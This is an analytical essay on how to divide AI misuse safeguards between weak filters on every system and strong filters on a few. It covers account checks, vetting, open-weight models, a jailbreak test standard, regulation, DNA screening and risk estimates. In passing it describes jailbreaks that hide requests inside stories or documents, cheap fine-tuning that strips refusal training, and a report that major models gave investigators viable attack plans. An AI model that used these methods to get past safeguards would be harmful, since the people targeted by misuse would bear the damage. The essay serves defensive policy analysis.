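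A security key is a small device that the owner plugs in or taps. It responds only to the genuine website, so a fake page cannot get a response to pass on. Google's *New research* (2019) reports that no user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. The key's design is a better reason to trust it than this result, because the sample included only two targeted attacks. A key that stopped only 22% of attacks would have stopped both about 5% of the time.

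Google estimated that only one user in a million faces attackers who break into a chosen account for about $750 and may keep trying for more than a month. It therefore uses a simple phone check widely and recommends security keys to people such as journalists and political campaign staff. In one experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when Google asked for it, so the company does not ask at every sign-in.

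According to Kim (2022) in *Making you safer with 2SV*, Google later enrolled more than 150 million users automatically in two-step verification, which asks for a second proof besides the password, and break-ins among them fell by 50%. Kim does not explain how Google measured this or what it compared these users with. The fall is also much smaller than the 96% in the table would suggest. One likely reason is that Google was already protecting these accounts by checking suspicious sign-ins.

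These percentages don't carry over directly to chatbots. A login check works because the owner of the account wants to keep the attacker out. A misuser who owns the account can just enter the code sent to his own phone. The closest match to a chatbot's sign-up page is a fallback check Google used, which accepted a code sent to any phone number. It stopped 100% of the bots but only 45% of the phishers. A phone check at sign-up should likewise slow down automated account creation, at least until the operator buys numbers from a vendor, but do almost nothing to stop a person who needs only one account.

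### Adding up weak signals

Besides enforcing limits, accounts let a provider look at a person's requests together. Even sophisticated attackers leave a record of their requests when they rent a leading model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) cites a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding tool against roughly thirty targets. Anthropic logged every call under an account. People who run a model on their own computers leave no such log.

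Suppose a cheap classifier raises a weak signal on 20% of a misuser's requests and on 2% of an honest user's. Blocking requests on that basis would stop few misusers and annoy many other people. But over 50 requests the misuser sets off an average of ten signals and the honest user one. The table assumes a million honest users and 100 misusers, with independent signals:

| Signals needed before a review | Misusers flagged | Honest users flagged |
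|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98 | About 3,200 |
| 8 | 81 | About 6 |

At a threshold of eight, more than nine in ten flagged accounts belong to misusers, although each signal alone is weak evidence of misuse. Real results would be worse because some honest users, such as microbiologists and security researchers, tend to trigger many signals.

The method fails if the misuser spreads the same 50 requests over ten accounts. Each account makes only five requests and produces about one signal, so none can reach eight. The price of an account therefore matters as much for this method as it does for rate limits.

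Providers can try to link accounts to one another. Anthropic connected DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods and synchronised traffic, and traced some to particular researchers. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes how the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts behind a covert campaign against American data centres.

To do this, a company has to record what people asked, when and where they asked it, and whose card they paid with, and compare those records across customers. Identity checks attach a legal name to that history. A leak or a court order could expose a patient's questions about a diagnosis or a journalist's questions about a source. The company can reduce the risk by storing only the dates and number of signals, which are enough for the calculation above, instead of the conversations. But staff reviewing a flagged account would then have no conversations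 to read, so they would catch fewer mistakes.

How a provider responds to suspicious accounts also matters. TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that American agencies have advised developers to subtly alter the answers they give to accounts they suspect of copying a model, without telling the account holder. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers with no way to find out or appeal. Asking a flagged user for ID, as Anthropic does, is more intrusive at first but gives an honest person a way to clear the matter up.

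### Vetted access and delayed release

Some developers check people before granting them access to the most capable models, as OpenAI does with its three levels of access for cybersecurity work. This approach puts strong safeguards on a few systems, but it can cover nearly all AI use for a particular task if no other available model can do the same work.

Vetting approves some misusers and rejects some honest applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 20 of whom plan a break-in, and the developer turns away 90% of the misusers and 5% of the honest applicants. It then rejects 18 misusers and 499 honest people, and gives two misusers a model that refuses less than the public version. A government ID shows who an applicant is but not what they intend, and someone who has never been caught has a clean record. Because some misusers will get through, approved accounts need closer monitoring than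 ordinary ones. Their smaller number makes this easier, since there are thousands of them instead of hundreds of millions.

Special access also attracts fraud. Anthropic found that attackers setting up accounts most often exploited the routes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened the checks on all three. Thieves have a reason to steal an approved account instead of applying for one, because its owner has already passed the ID check. A text-message code would protect such an account poorly against targeted attackers. Google's results support OpenAI's requirement that people with trusted access use hardware-backed passkeys, which resist phishing in much the same way as security keys.

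Developers can also withhold a model until its filters improve, as Dario Amodei announced for Anthropic's newest models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The benefit of the delay depends on how soon people can get the same ability elsewhere. Suppose misusers would make 100 attempts a month at something only the new model can do. Today's filter would let 50 succeed, and a better one, ready in three months, would let 10 succeed. After nine months, anyone can download an equally capable model. Over those nine months, releasing the model immediately would lead to 210 successes, while waiting for the better filter would lead to 60. If a rival releases an equally capable model after one month, with a filter that keeps letting half of the attempts through, misusers would switch to it, and the delay would lower the total only from 450 to 400.

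Honest users lose three months of access in either case, including people who would have used the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Giving vetted defenders access during the pause recovers part of that loss. Their head start is most useful when a rival or an open-weight model is close behind.

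## Getting safeguards onto nearly every system

Weak filters lose much of their benefit if even a small part of the market lacks them. In the running example, a weak filter blocks 30% of harmful requests, and 80% of blocked people try once more. The table shows how much misuse the filters prevent if the people who retry can find an unfiltered system whenever one exists.

| Share of misuse attempts that first meet a weak filter | Misuse prevented |
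|---|---|
| 100% | 13.2% |
| 95% | 5.7% |
| 80% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 3.0% |

Extending safeguards from 95% of systems to 100% prevents more misuse than extending them from 0% to 95%. Misuse could fall more gradually in practice, because an obscure chatbot without safeguards might escape notice for a while, but people who trade jailbreaks online also trade the names of chatbots that don't refuse.

A common minimum standard against scams has to cover hundreds of AI systems, but a standard against difficult break-ins may only need to cover the few systems that can help with them.

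### Protection that depends on the weakest member

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this kind of problem in 1983, in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*. He imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds a sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall and floods everyone, so nobody gains by building higher than the lowest of their neighbours' walls. But nobody gains by building much lower either, because their own fields would flood too. Hirshleifer therefore expected people to neglect such shared protection less than the ordinary kind, where contributions add up and each person can rely on the others.

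Hal Varian applied the idea to computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). When security depends on the weakest member, the member with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for all. Adding members makes the system less secure. If each company has a 95% chance of installing a good filter, the chance that all of them do is 60% with ten companies and 0.6% with a hundred.

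AI companies have less incentive to protect against damage than Hirshleifer's landowners, because the damage from a lax filter falls mostly on strangers. Suppose ten companies offer equally capable systems, and determined misusers would do $100 million of damage a year. A good filter costs each company $2 million a year in staff, computing and customers annoyed by false alarms. Assume for simplicity that if all ten companies install the filter, at a total cost of $20 million a year, they prevent all the damage.

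If one company drops its filter, it saves $2 million, but the misusers all move to its system and the full $100 million of damage returns. The company still comes out ahead if fines, lawsuits and lost reputation cost it less than 2% of that damage. The other nine companies still spend $18 million on filters, which no longer stop anyone willing to switch. Each company that drops its filter gives the others more reason to do the same. A second company to do so would share the misusers with the first, so it gains if it bears less than 4% of the damage on its own system.

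| Share of the damage that a lax company bears | Where the ten companies end up |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Nobody filters |
| 2% to 20% | Everybody filters or nobody does, depending on where they start |
| Above 20% | Everybody filters |

In the middle range, no company would be the first to install a filter or the first to remove one. A regulator that got all ten to adopt filters at the same time might need only modest penalties to keep the filters in place. The numbers are invented, and real companies also differ in size and in how much they care about misuse. This reasoning doesn't apply to casual misusers, who don't switch systems, so every filter stops some of them whatever the other companies do.

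*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) modelled a different part of the market, in which one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses. A travel agency, for example, might use the model to answer customers and lose business when the model gives bad legal advice about cancellations. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each business over the fee. The businesses can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

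In this model, competition generally makes the businesses spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may spend too little, because its fees capture only part of what its safety training is worth to everyone else. A legal minimum raises safety spending, but a strict one lowers profits and might lead the supplier to leave the market. Tsoy contrasts this with an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, in which a weak safety rule could reduce safety.

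The encouraging result about competition probably doesn't extend to misuse, because the businesses Tsoy models bear the losses from their own accidents, while a chatbot company bears little of the loss when a customer uses its product to defraud someone else. The main model also has only one supplier, so it doesn't capture rival AI companies undercutting one another, and it leaves out catastrophic harm. The finding about suppliers is more relevant. Safety training done once by the supplier protects every business that uses its AI model, so a minimum standard for suppliers would cover many products.

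### Open-weight models

Even if every company that runs a chatbot agreed to a minimum standard, people could still run downloaded models without filters. The main remaining safeguard is the model's refusal training, which takes little time or money to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training by training it further on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that this could be done in minutes with a few dozen examples, and that techniques meant to resist such tampering were still inadequate. Most people don't even need to do this, since they can download one of the thousands of models that others have already altered.

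Filtering the training data holds up better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material about biological threats before training a model. The model remained ignorant of them even after further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about such threats. However, the model could still use dangerous material that a user pasted into a conversation. Filtering also suits narrow technical subjects better than fraud, because any model able to write business emails can also write scams.

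The best open-weight models are now some months behind the best closed ones, which is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' early 2026 estimate of less than a year. This lag hardly matters for scams and sexual images, because older models are already good enough to produce them. It does give defenders some time to prepare for the hardest cyberattacks, until one developer, in any country, releases the weights of a model that is good enough for them.

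Kimi K3.1 Pro refuses nearly all plain harmful requests, which suggests that default safeguards can still stop many casual misusers of open-weight models. Suppose that of 100 casual misusers, 60 use an open-weight model through a hosting company, 30 run an unaltered copy at home, and 10 run an altered copy because it came up first in a search. If the model refuses 95% of plain requests and everyone gives up after a refusal, the default safeguards stop 85 or 86 of them. Determined misusers will look for the altered copy, so the safeguards stop almost none of them.

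The default is therefore worth some effort, even though anyone can undo it. The share of people who end up with an altered copy depends partly on how easy such copies are to find. Gomes points to programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which let people run models on an ordinary computer, where no provider monitors their use. If such programs offered only unaltered models in their standard menus, casual users would be less likely to come across altered ones.

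### Whether restricting open models would help

The case for restricting the release of model weights is that nobody can recall or repair copies people have already downloaded. One release therefore permanently sets the minimum level of protection for everyone, making it the weakest link in Hirshleifer's terms.

Gomes argues that restrictions on open models may weaken safety. If people cannot get these models legitimately, he expects some to use unofficial channels and others to turn to providers outside Western regulation, where nobody can audit what they do. Countries without their own computing infrastructure would also depend more on foreign companies. He cites a count that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI needs. For many other countries, a downloaded model is the only realistic way to run a capable system without sending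 data abroad.

His evidence of displacement is indirect. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both show that people get around restrictions on things they want. But an office worker who uses a banned chatbot to summarise a report isn't a misuser, and the smuggled chips had already been made. If no developer released the weights of a new model, people could switch only to stolen copies or weaker models.

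Gomes is more convincing when he points out that closed models share this weakness. Qi and colleagues also removed the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through the service that let customers train their own versions. The provider of a closed model can at least inspect the training examples, filter the answers separately and shut the service down, none of which is possible once the weights are public.

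He also identifies a gap in European law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and people who modify a model take on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. Removing safeguards takes so little computing that it falls far below the threshold. Gomes would put controls in the hardware, using chips that can prove what they are running, and have a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency oversee them. This would take years, and chips already in use would lack the feature.

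Restriction therefore helps most with a dangerous new ability that no open model yet has, provided every developer who could release a model with that ability chooses not to. It does little about scams or sexual images, because models that can produce them are already public. It would also take useful tools away from honest users, such as the investigators at Hugging Face.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

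One way to improve the weakest systems' safeguards is to agree on a test that every system should pass. Timm and colleagues published one, the FAR.AI Minimal Standard, with their July 2026 results. Under this standard, developers should use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards against common jailbreaks, and no known or easily discovered jailbreak should reliably get a model to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

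The team defined "common" by collecting 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three of them can carry a harmful request on their own, for example by embedding it in a story or a half-finished document. The others add to an attack or disguise it. Developers can combine the techniques into more than 100 million jailbreaks and test a sample automatically.

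Timm and colleagues give two reasons why all frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models, could meet the standard. First, the necessary defences are publicly described, and several companies already use them in their products. Second, weaknesses that a cheap automated search can find are easy to patch, because the same search supplies examples to use in fixing them. Their results offer some support. They also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models on the leaderboard, so at least two companies had reached this level a model generation earlier.

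The argument is weaker for smaller developers, which may know how a defence works but lack the staff to build and maintain it. The developer of an open-weight model could also pass the test by putting filters on its own chatbot, while downloaded copies without those filters fail.

The standard is deliberately low, and the team says that passing doesn't make a model secure. Planners can best use it to find the capable system with the weakest safeguards. Failing carries no penalty, though a large customer could make passing a condition of buying.

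### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, each company agreed to four layers of control:

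- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor who does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, and its text leaves open turning the steps into law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

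In early December the companies added deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

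The September commitments and the December deadlines set no requirements for misuse filters. A company could meet all of them without blocking any more requests, because an auditor can only check a filter against a target, and each company sets its own. The minimum standards due in January could include a target, such as passing FAR.AI's tests, but they would cover only six companies. Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer are outside the accord, so someone refused by a signatory could try other capable systems.

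### The EU ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, as well as systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban, whose wording Jarovsky (2026) sets out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, covers providers whose systems are intended to make such material. It also covers providers whose systems can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it "without requiring significant technical modification", if those providers lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people report. Someone who uses another company's system breaks the ban only by using it to make such material.

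In the second situation, the ban sets a minimum standard for ordinary image generators as well as prohibiting specialised sites. It applies to every provider on the EU market regardless of size, so on paper its coverage is nearly complete. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. But the law sets no catch rate, and "reliably" could mean 90% or 99.9%. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (Techkoll, 2026).

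Whether the ban covers an open-weight model depends largely on what counts as significant technical modification. The ban would probably cover an image model whose filter a user can switch off with one setting, but it might not cover a model that someone first has to train on new images. Small adapter files are in between, since making one takes skill but adding one to a model takes a few clicks.

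Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the limit is whichever is lower. A nudification site with €2 million in annual revenue would risk at most €140,000, and only if the authorities could find its owner. In the earlier example with ten companies, a company kept its filter only if the penalty reached a certain share of the damage. The EU's penalties are probably large enough for a company like xAI, but too small or too hard to collect for many specialised sites.

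Those sites account for much of the harm. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. On these sites, 50 members, 46 of them women, appeared in sexual deepfakes or were linked to them in some other way. Manipulated images of eight members were still online. For another 22, a site had put a link to a nudification tool next to their portrait or biography. Shultz and colleagues observed that the EU's strongest duties for online platforms fall on the largest ones, while most of the harm is on small sites, often outside the EU.

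They want the ban to cover pages that link to such tools, as well as misuse of open-weight models. They would also require app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. These measures would improve coverage without the sites' cooperation. Britain has instead made it a crime to make or supply nudification tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the new offences.

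### What DNA suppliers have learned about screening

Companies that make DNA to order have tried for years to put an imperfect check on nearly every sale. A customer sends a genetic sequence, and the company ships the matching DNA. Most research with such DNA is harmless, but someone could try to order parts of a dangerous virus. Many suppliers compare each order with a list of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. The members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which agreed on common screening rules in 2009, say they represent about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

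In a test published in 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval, and 36 shipped them. The suppliers broke no law, and some may have trusted the customer, an organisation that works on biosecurity. But if a simple disguise can get past the checks at almost every supplier, those checks give little protection, however many companies run them.

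AI tools then created a new way around screening programs, which look for similarity to known dangerous sequences. The tools can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks different while its shape, and perhaps its function, stays the same. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues used such tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern on computers, without making the proteins. The screening programs they tested missed many of the variants. The researchers worked confidentially with the programs' developers on a patch, and the patched programs caught about 97% of the variants most likely to still work.

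The patch spread quickly because many suppliers use the same few screening programs. Shared classifiers could bring AI companies the same benefit, but their safeguards could then all fail at once. The remaining 3% would matter more if buyers could keep trying unnoticed. A DNA supplier that flags an order can question the customer and has their name and delivery address, while a chatbot company often has only a user's email address.

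The incentives are much like those in AI. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it can be cheaper and faster. In a 2024 framework, the White House science office tried to change this by telling federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. This gave suppliers that wanted their business a reason to screen, but suppliers with no such customers still had little reason to. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. The Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would go further than the American framework by making screening a legal duty.

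DNA synthesis has its own version of the open-weight problem. Benchtop machines let a laboratory make short pieces of DNA without ordering them from anyone. A manufacturer can build screening into the machine and require it to check sequences online, and the Commission's proposal covers these machines too. But the manufacturer has to do this before the sale, since it may have no way to add the check to a machine that a buyer keeps offline.

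## Dividing effort between casual and determined misusers

Public health officials have long had to choose between helping the people at greatest risk and lowering everyone's risk a little. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose compared these strategies in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). In the high-risk approach, a doctor finds and treats the patients most likely to have a heart attack. In the population approach, a government might persuade food companies to use less salt.

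Risk factors such as blood pressure usually follow a bell curve, with most people near the middle and few at the dangerous end. As *Combating Disease Mongering* explains, Rose reasoned that the many people at low risk may produce more cases than the few at high risk, so shifting the whole curve toward lower risk can prevent more cases than treating those at high risk.

Suppose 9,000 people each have a 1% chance of a heart attack in the next ten years, and another 1,000 have a 5% chance. The low-risk group will have about 90 heart attacks and the high-risk group about 50. A change in diet that lowers everyone's risk by a quarter prevents about 35 heart attacks, while a drug that halves the high-risk group's risk prevents about 25. The diet prevents more heart attacks even though it lowers a typical person's risk only from 1% to 0.75%.

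Dementia seems to follow this pattern. *How many future dementia cases would be missed* concludes from a long-running cohort that a programme for high-risk people would miss most future cases. It cites earlier work in which four risk scores classified 84% to 91% of the people who later developed dementia as normal-risk.

The main reply in favour of targeting is that some harms are much more concentrated. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* notes that the high-risk approach can be more efficient when many cases come from the high-risk group. If the 1,000 high-risk people in the example each had a 20% chance of a heart attack, they would have 200 of the 290 heart attacks. The drug would then prevent 100 and the diet about 73. In general, targeting prevents more cases when the high-risk group has more than *u*/*t* of all cases, where *u* is the share of all cases that a universal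 measure prevents and *t* is the share of the high-risk group's cases that a targeted measure prevents. In this example, the threshold is half of all cases.

Rose also warned that a population measure exposes everyone to its side effects, although each person has little chance of benefiting. For AI filters, the equivalent side effect is false alarms. Targeting has a weakness too, because *The High-benefit Approach* notes that the people at highest risk are not always the ones whom treatment helps. A state-backed hacking group might do the most damage of any misuser and be the hardest to stop. A planner therefore needs to know how much of a group's harm a safeguard can prevent, as well as how much harm the group does.

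### Counting incidents and counting harm

Suppose 10,000 casual misusers each do 1 unit of harm a year and ten determined misusers each do 10,000. Weak filters on every system prevent half of the casual group's harm and 5% of the determined group's expected harm. Strong filters on the few systems that can enable severe harm prevent 90% of the determined group's harm and none of the casual group's.

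| | No safeguards | Weak filters everywhere | Strong filters on a few | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10,010 | 5,010 | 10,001 | 5,001 |
| Harm from casual misusers | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Harm from determined misusers | 100,000 | 95,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Total harm | 110,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 14,500 |
| Reduction in harm | None | 9% | 82% | 87% |

The weak filters halve the number of incidents but cut harm by only 9%. The strong filters prevent only nine of the 10,010 incidents but cut harm by 82%.

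The weak filters would prevent more harm than the strong safeguards if determined misusers caused less than 37% of all harm. The table shows how far each number would have to move, with the others unchanged, to reverse the ranking.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Weak filters prevent more harm if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from each determined misuser | 10,000 | Below about 590 |
| Number of casual misusers | 10,000 | Above 170,000 |
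| Share of the determined group that strong filters stop | 90% | Below 10% |
| Share of blocked determined misusers who succeed elsewhere | 0% | Above 89% |

The last row assumes that the weak filters keep their full effect. Most of these margins are wide, so a planner doesn't need precise estimates. Even with one determined misuser instead of ten, the strong filters would prevent 9,000 units of harm and the weak ones 5,500.

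Combining the policies helps, as combining universal and targeted masks did in Worby and Chang's model. Once the strong filters are in place, casual misusers cause half of the remaining harm. Adding the weak filters then prevents another 5,500 units of harm, as much as raising the strong filters' success rate from 90% to 95.5%, so the better choice is whichever costs less.

Incident counts are a particularly poor guide when severe harm is rare. Suppose each of the ten determined misusers has a 1% chance of success, and a success does a million units of harm. The expected harm is still 100,000 units a year, but there is about a 90% chance that nobody succeeds in a given year, even without safeguards. A planner could remove the strong filters, see no change for years and wrongly conclude that they were useless. Only tests of the filters and of what the models can do would show the difference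 sooner.

### When releasing the weights is an option

Filters on a few systems work by keeping an ability scarce, which also keeps it from people who would use it for defence. Daniel Commey models this tradeoff in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, which compares four ways to release a powerful model.

Commey distinguishes opportunistic adversaries, who use whatever is easy to get, from sophisticated ones, who can steal a model, copy it or find a foreign equivalent. These correspond roughly to casual and determined misusers. A third group, defenders, includes the many people and organisations that maintain software and could use the model to protect that software.

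Default safeguards on an open-weight model deter some opportunistic misuse but do nothing against sophisticated adversaries, who remove them. They also cause friction for defenders, whose legitimate requests the model sometimes refuses. If nothing else differs, the safeguards are worth having when

*δm* > *fD*,

where *m* is the harm from opportunistic misuse without them, *δ* is the share they deter, *D* is the value of the defenders' work and *f* is the share of that value lost to friction. With Commey's illustrative values, *δ* = 0.62 and *f* = 0.13, this is true whenever *m* is more than about a fifth of *D*.

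The substitution rate, *λ*, is the rate at which members of a group find an adequate replacement for a model they cannot get. The average wait is 1/*λ* years, and the share of the group still without a substitute after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). Commey sets *λ* at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After a year of restriction, 39% of the adversaries and half of the defenders would still have no substitute. Releasing the model then would newly equip these people, along with nearly all the opportunistic misusers.

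Restriction can therefore delay defenders more than the adversaries it is meant to stop. That alone doesn't make release the better choice, because release also increases opportunistic misuse and can't be reversed.

Commey calculated which policy was best in 2,048 combinations of inputs:

| Policy | When it tends to be best | Share of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with default safeguards | Moderate opportunistic misuse | 43.6% |
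| Early access for selected defenders, then public release | Higher misuse, when wide defensive use is also valuable | 31.3% |
| Controlled access only | Severe misuse, and adversaries find substitutes slowly | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Very low misuse | 6.8% |

These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. It was also best much more often when there was more opportunistic misuse, in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest.

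Early access for defenders helps only if they act quickly. With Commey's main values, defenders have about a 70% chance of putting protection in place during a one-year head start, before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months, the chance falls to 11%, and even an unlimited head start would hardly improve it.

Commey treats the model's inputs as illustrative, and none of them comes from measurements of real misuse. They include the value placed on avoiding a catastrophe. The model also assumes that a developer keeps to its announced policy and that a substitute is either adequate or useless. Its least realistic assumption may be that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, because the most likely substitute is a new open-weight AI model, which both groups could download on the same day. The model is most useful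 to a planner as a list of quantities to estimate, and a planner cannot use it to choose a policy without those estimates.

### From a filter test to a risk estimate

A developer that knows how long its filter resists attack still has to work out how much harm the filter prevents. Clymer and colleagues show how to do this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. Their example covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

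The developer first estimates how much time each novice would spend on an attempt, and how the chance of success grows with that time. It makes these estimates for a world without its assistant and for one where the assistant has no safeguards. It then has testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and adds the time this takes to the novice's task. The invented numbers below assume 1,000 novices a year and safeguards that take six months to get past.

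| Time a novice will spend | Novices | Chance of success without the assistant | With an unprotected assistant | With a protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 800 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 6 months | 150 | 0.2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 50 | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.8 | 5.8 | 1.3 |

Getting past the safeguards takes novices six months, so those who will spend no longer than that do no better than they would without the assistant. Those who will spend a year have six months left to use it. The unprotected assistant adds 5.0 successes a year and the protected one adds 0.5, so the safeguards remove 90% of the added risk. Multiplying the 0.5 by the average damage from a success gives the expected added damage per year, which can be compared with the limit.

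The estimate changes as people share new jailbreaks, so testing has to continue after release. In the example, the developer forecasts the risk a month ahead because it assumes fixing a problem may take that long. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could afford them.

The method measures the risk that one assistant adds, which can be misleading when others are available. If a rival already offers an equally capable assistant without safeguards, the expected number of successes is 5.8 a year before the developer releases anything, so the developer's assistant adds almost nothing even if it is unprotected too. Ten companies could each use this reasoning to show that they added no risk while novices went on succeeding at that rate. Strong safeguards on one assistant wouldn't lower the rate, since novices could use another. A regulator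 therefore needs an estimate of the total risk from all available systems as well as each developer's safety case.

The safety case also covers only novices, so in the example with ten determined misusers, a well-funded group could cause most of the harm without being covered.

### Where researchers expect a major attack to come from

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, an October 2026 Belfer Center paper by four researchers, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could lead to a major terrorist attack aided by AI. It ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong. Stephen Casper, a co-author, told the Harvard Gazette that a major attack meant one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

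Pazzanese (2026) reported in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that Casper expects the attacker to use either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight model. If that is right, strengthening safeguards on the best-protected closed model would do little to prevent the first such attack. Money would do more if spent on safeguards at the least protected company whose model is capable enough, or on testing open models before release.

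This is a forecast, but two recent tests bear on it. Tech Against Terrorism tested how models respond to requests for help with terrorism, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. That fits the expectation that weak safeguards are common among the alternatives. But the US Government Accountability Office reported in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for attacks, including bombings and strikes on the electrical grid. Juelich (2026), another co-author of the Belfer Center analysis, describes this in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. Evidently, even models with strong filters for biology can help with other kinds of attack.

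Juelich also interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who said it had begun using AI years earlier. Some determined misusers are therefore already familiar with these tools and won't need to learn them from scratch when a more capable one appears.

### A procedure for dividing the effort

A planner can use the same five steps for each kind of misuse:

1. **Classify the harm.** Estimate how many people attempt it, how much damage one success does and whether a few people cause most of it. If it spreads from one AI agent to another, use the outbreak calculation instead.
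2. **Count the systems that can enable it.** Test open-weight models as well as closed ones, and give the testers the tools that a misuser would have.
3. **Estimate displacement and persistence.** Work out what share of blocked people would succeed elsewhere, and how much time and money they would spend.
4. **Set a floor for every system.** Choose safeguards that cost little and rarely block honest users, such as refusal training and a cheap classifier.
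5. **Add strength where severe capability is scarce.** Start with the least protected system that is capable enough.

The second step comes early because, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, capability sets the upper limit of the threat. Within that limit, the threat depends on how readily a model helps. A strong filter is wasted if the model can't enable the harm anyway, or if people can avoid the filter by using an equally capable model.

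To compare two ways of spending the same money, a planner can estimate the harm that each would prevent per dollar:

*H* × *c* × *e* × (1 − *s*) / cost.

*H* is the yearly harm of that kind, *c* is the share of that harm done through the protected systems, *e* is the strength of the safeguard, and *s* is the share of blocked harm that happens anyway through another system. All of these should be weighted by harm, not by the number of attempts.

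Weak safeguards on every system should not always be funded first. In the example with 10,000 casual misusers, the strong filters prevent nine times as much harm as the weak ones, so they are the better purchase unless they cost more than nine times as much. However, cascades have made computing inexpensive, so the two policies now compete mainly for skilled staff. Weak safeguards take less staff time if companies use ready-made classifiers than if each company develops its own.

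### Sexualised images

One fake sexual image can seriously harm the person it shows, but no single user causes most of the total harm. Many systems can make such images, including models that people run at home, so most of the effort should go into weak safeguards on every system rather than strong safeguards on a few.

Suppose misusers try to make 1,000 images a week, 600 of them through a company's public chatbot and 200 through its separate app. If 40% of blocked attempts succeed elsewhere, a filter that blocks 90% of attempts on the chatbot would prevent 324 images. Improving that filter to 99% would prevent 32 more. Adding the original filter to the app instead would prevent 108 more, and probably others as well, because the app is the easiest place for blocked chatbot users to go.

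Account bans also help, since some people misuse a system repeatedly. If X had closed each account in Fontana and colleagues' sample after its first sexualised image of a real person, and nobody had opened a new account, at least 45% of those images would not have appeared.

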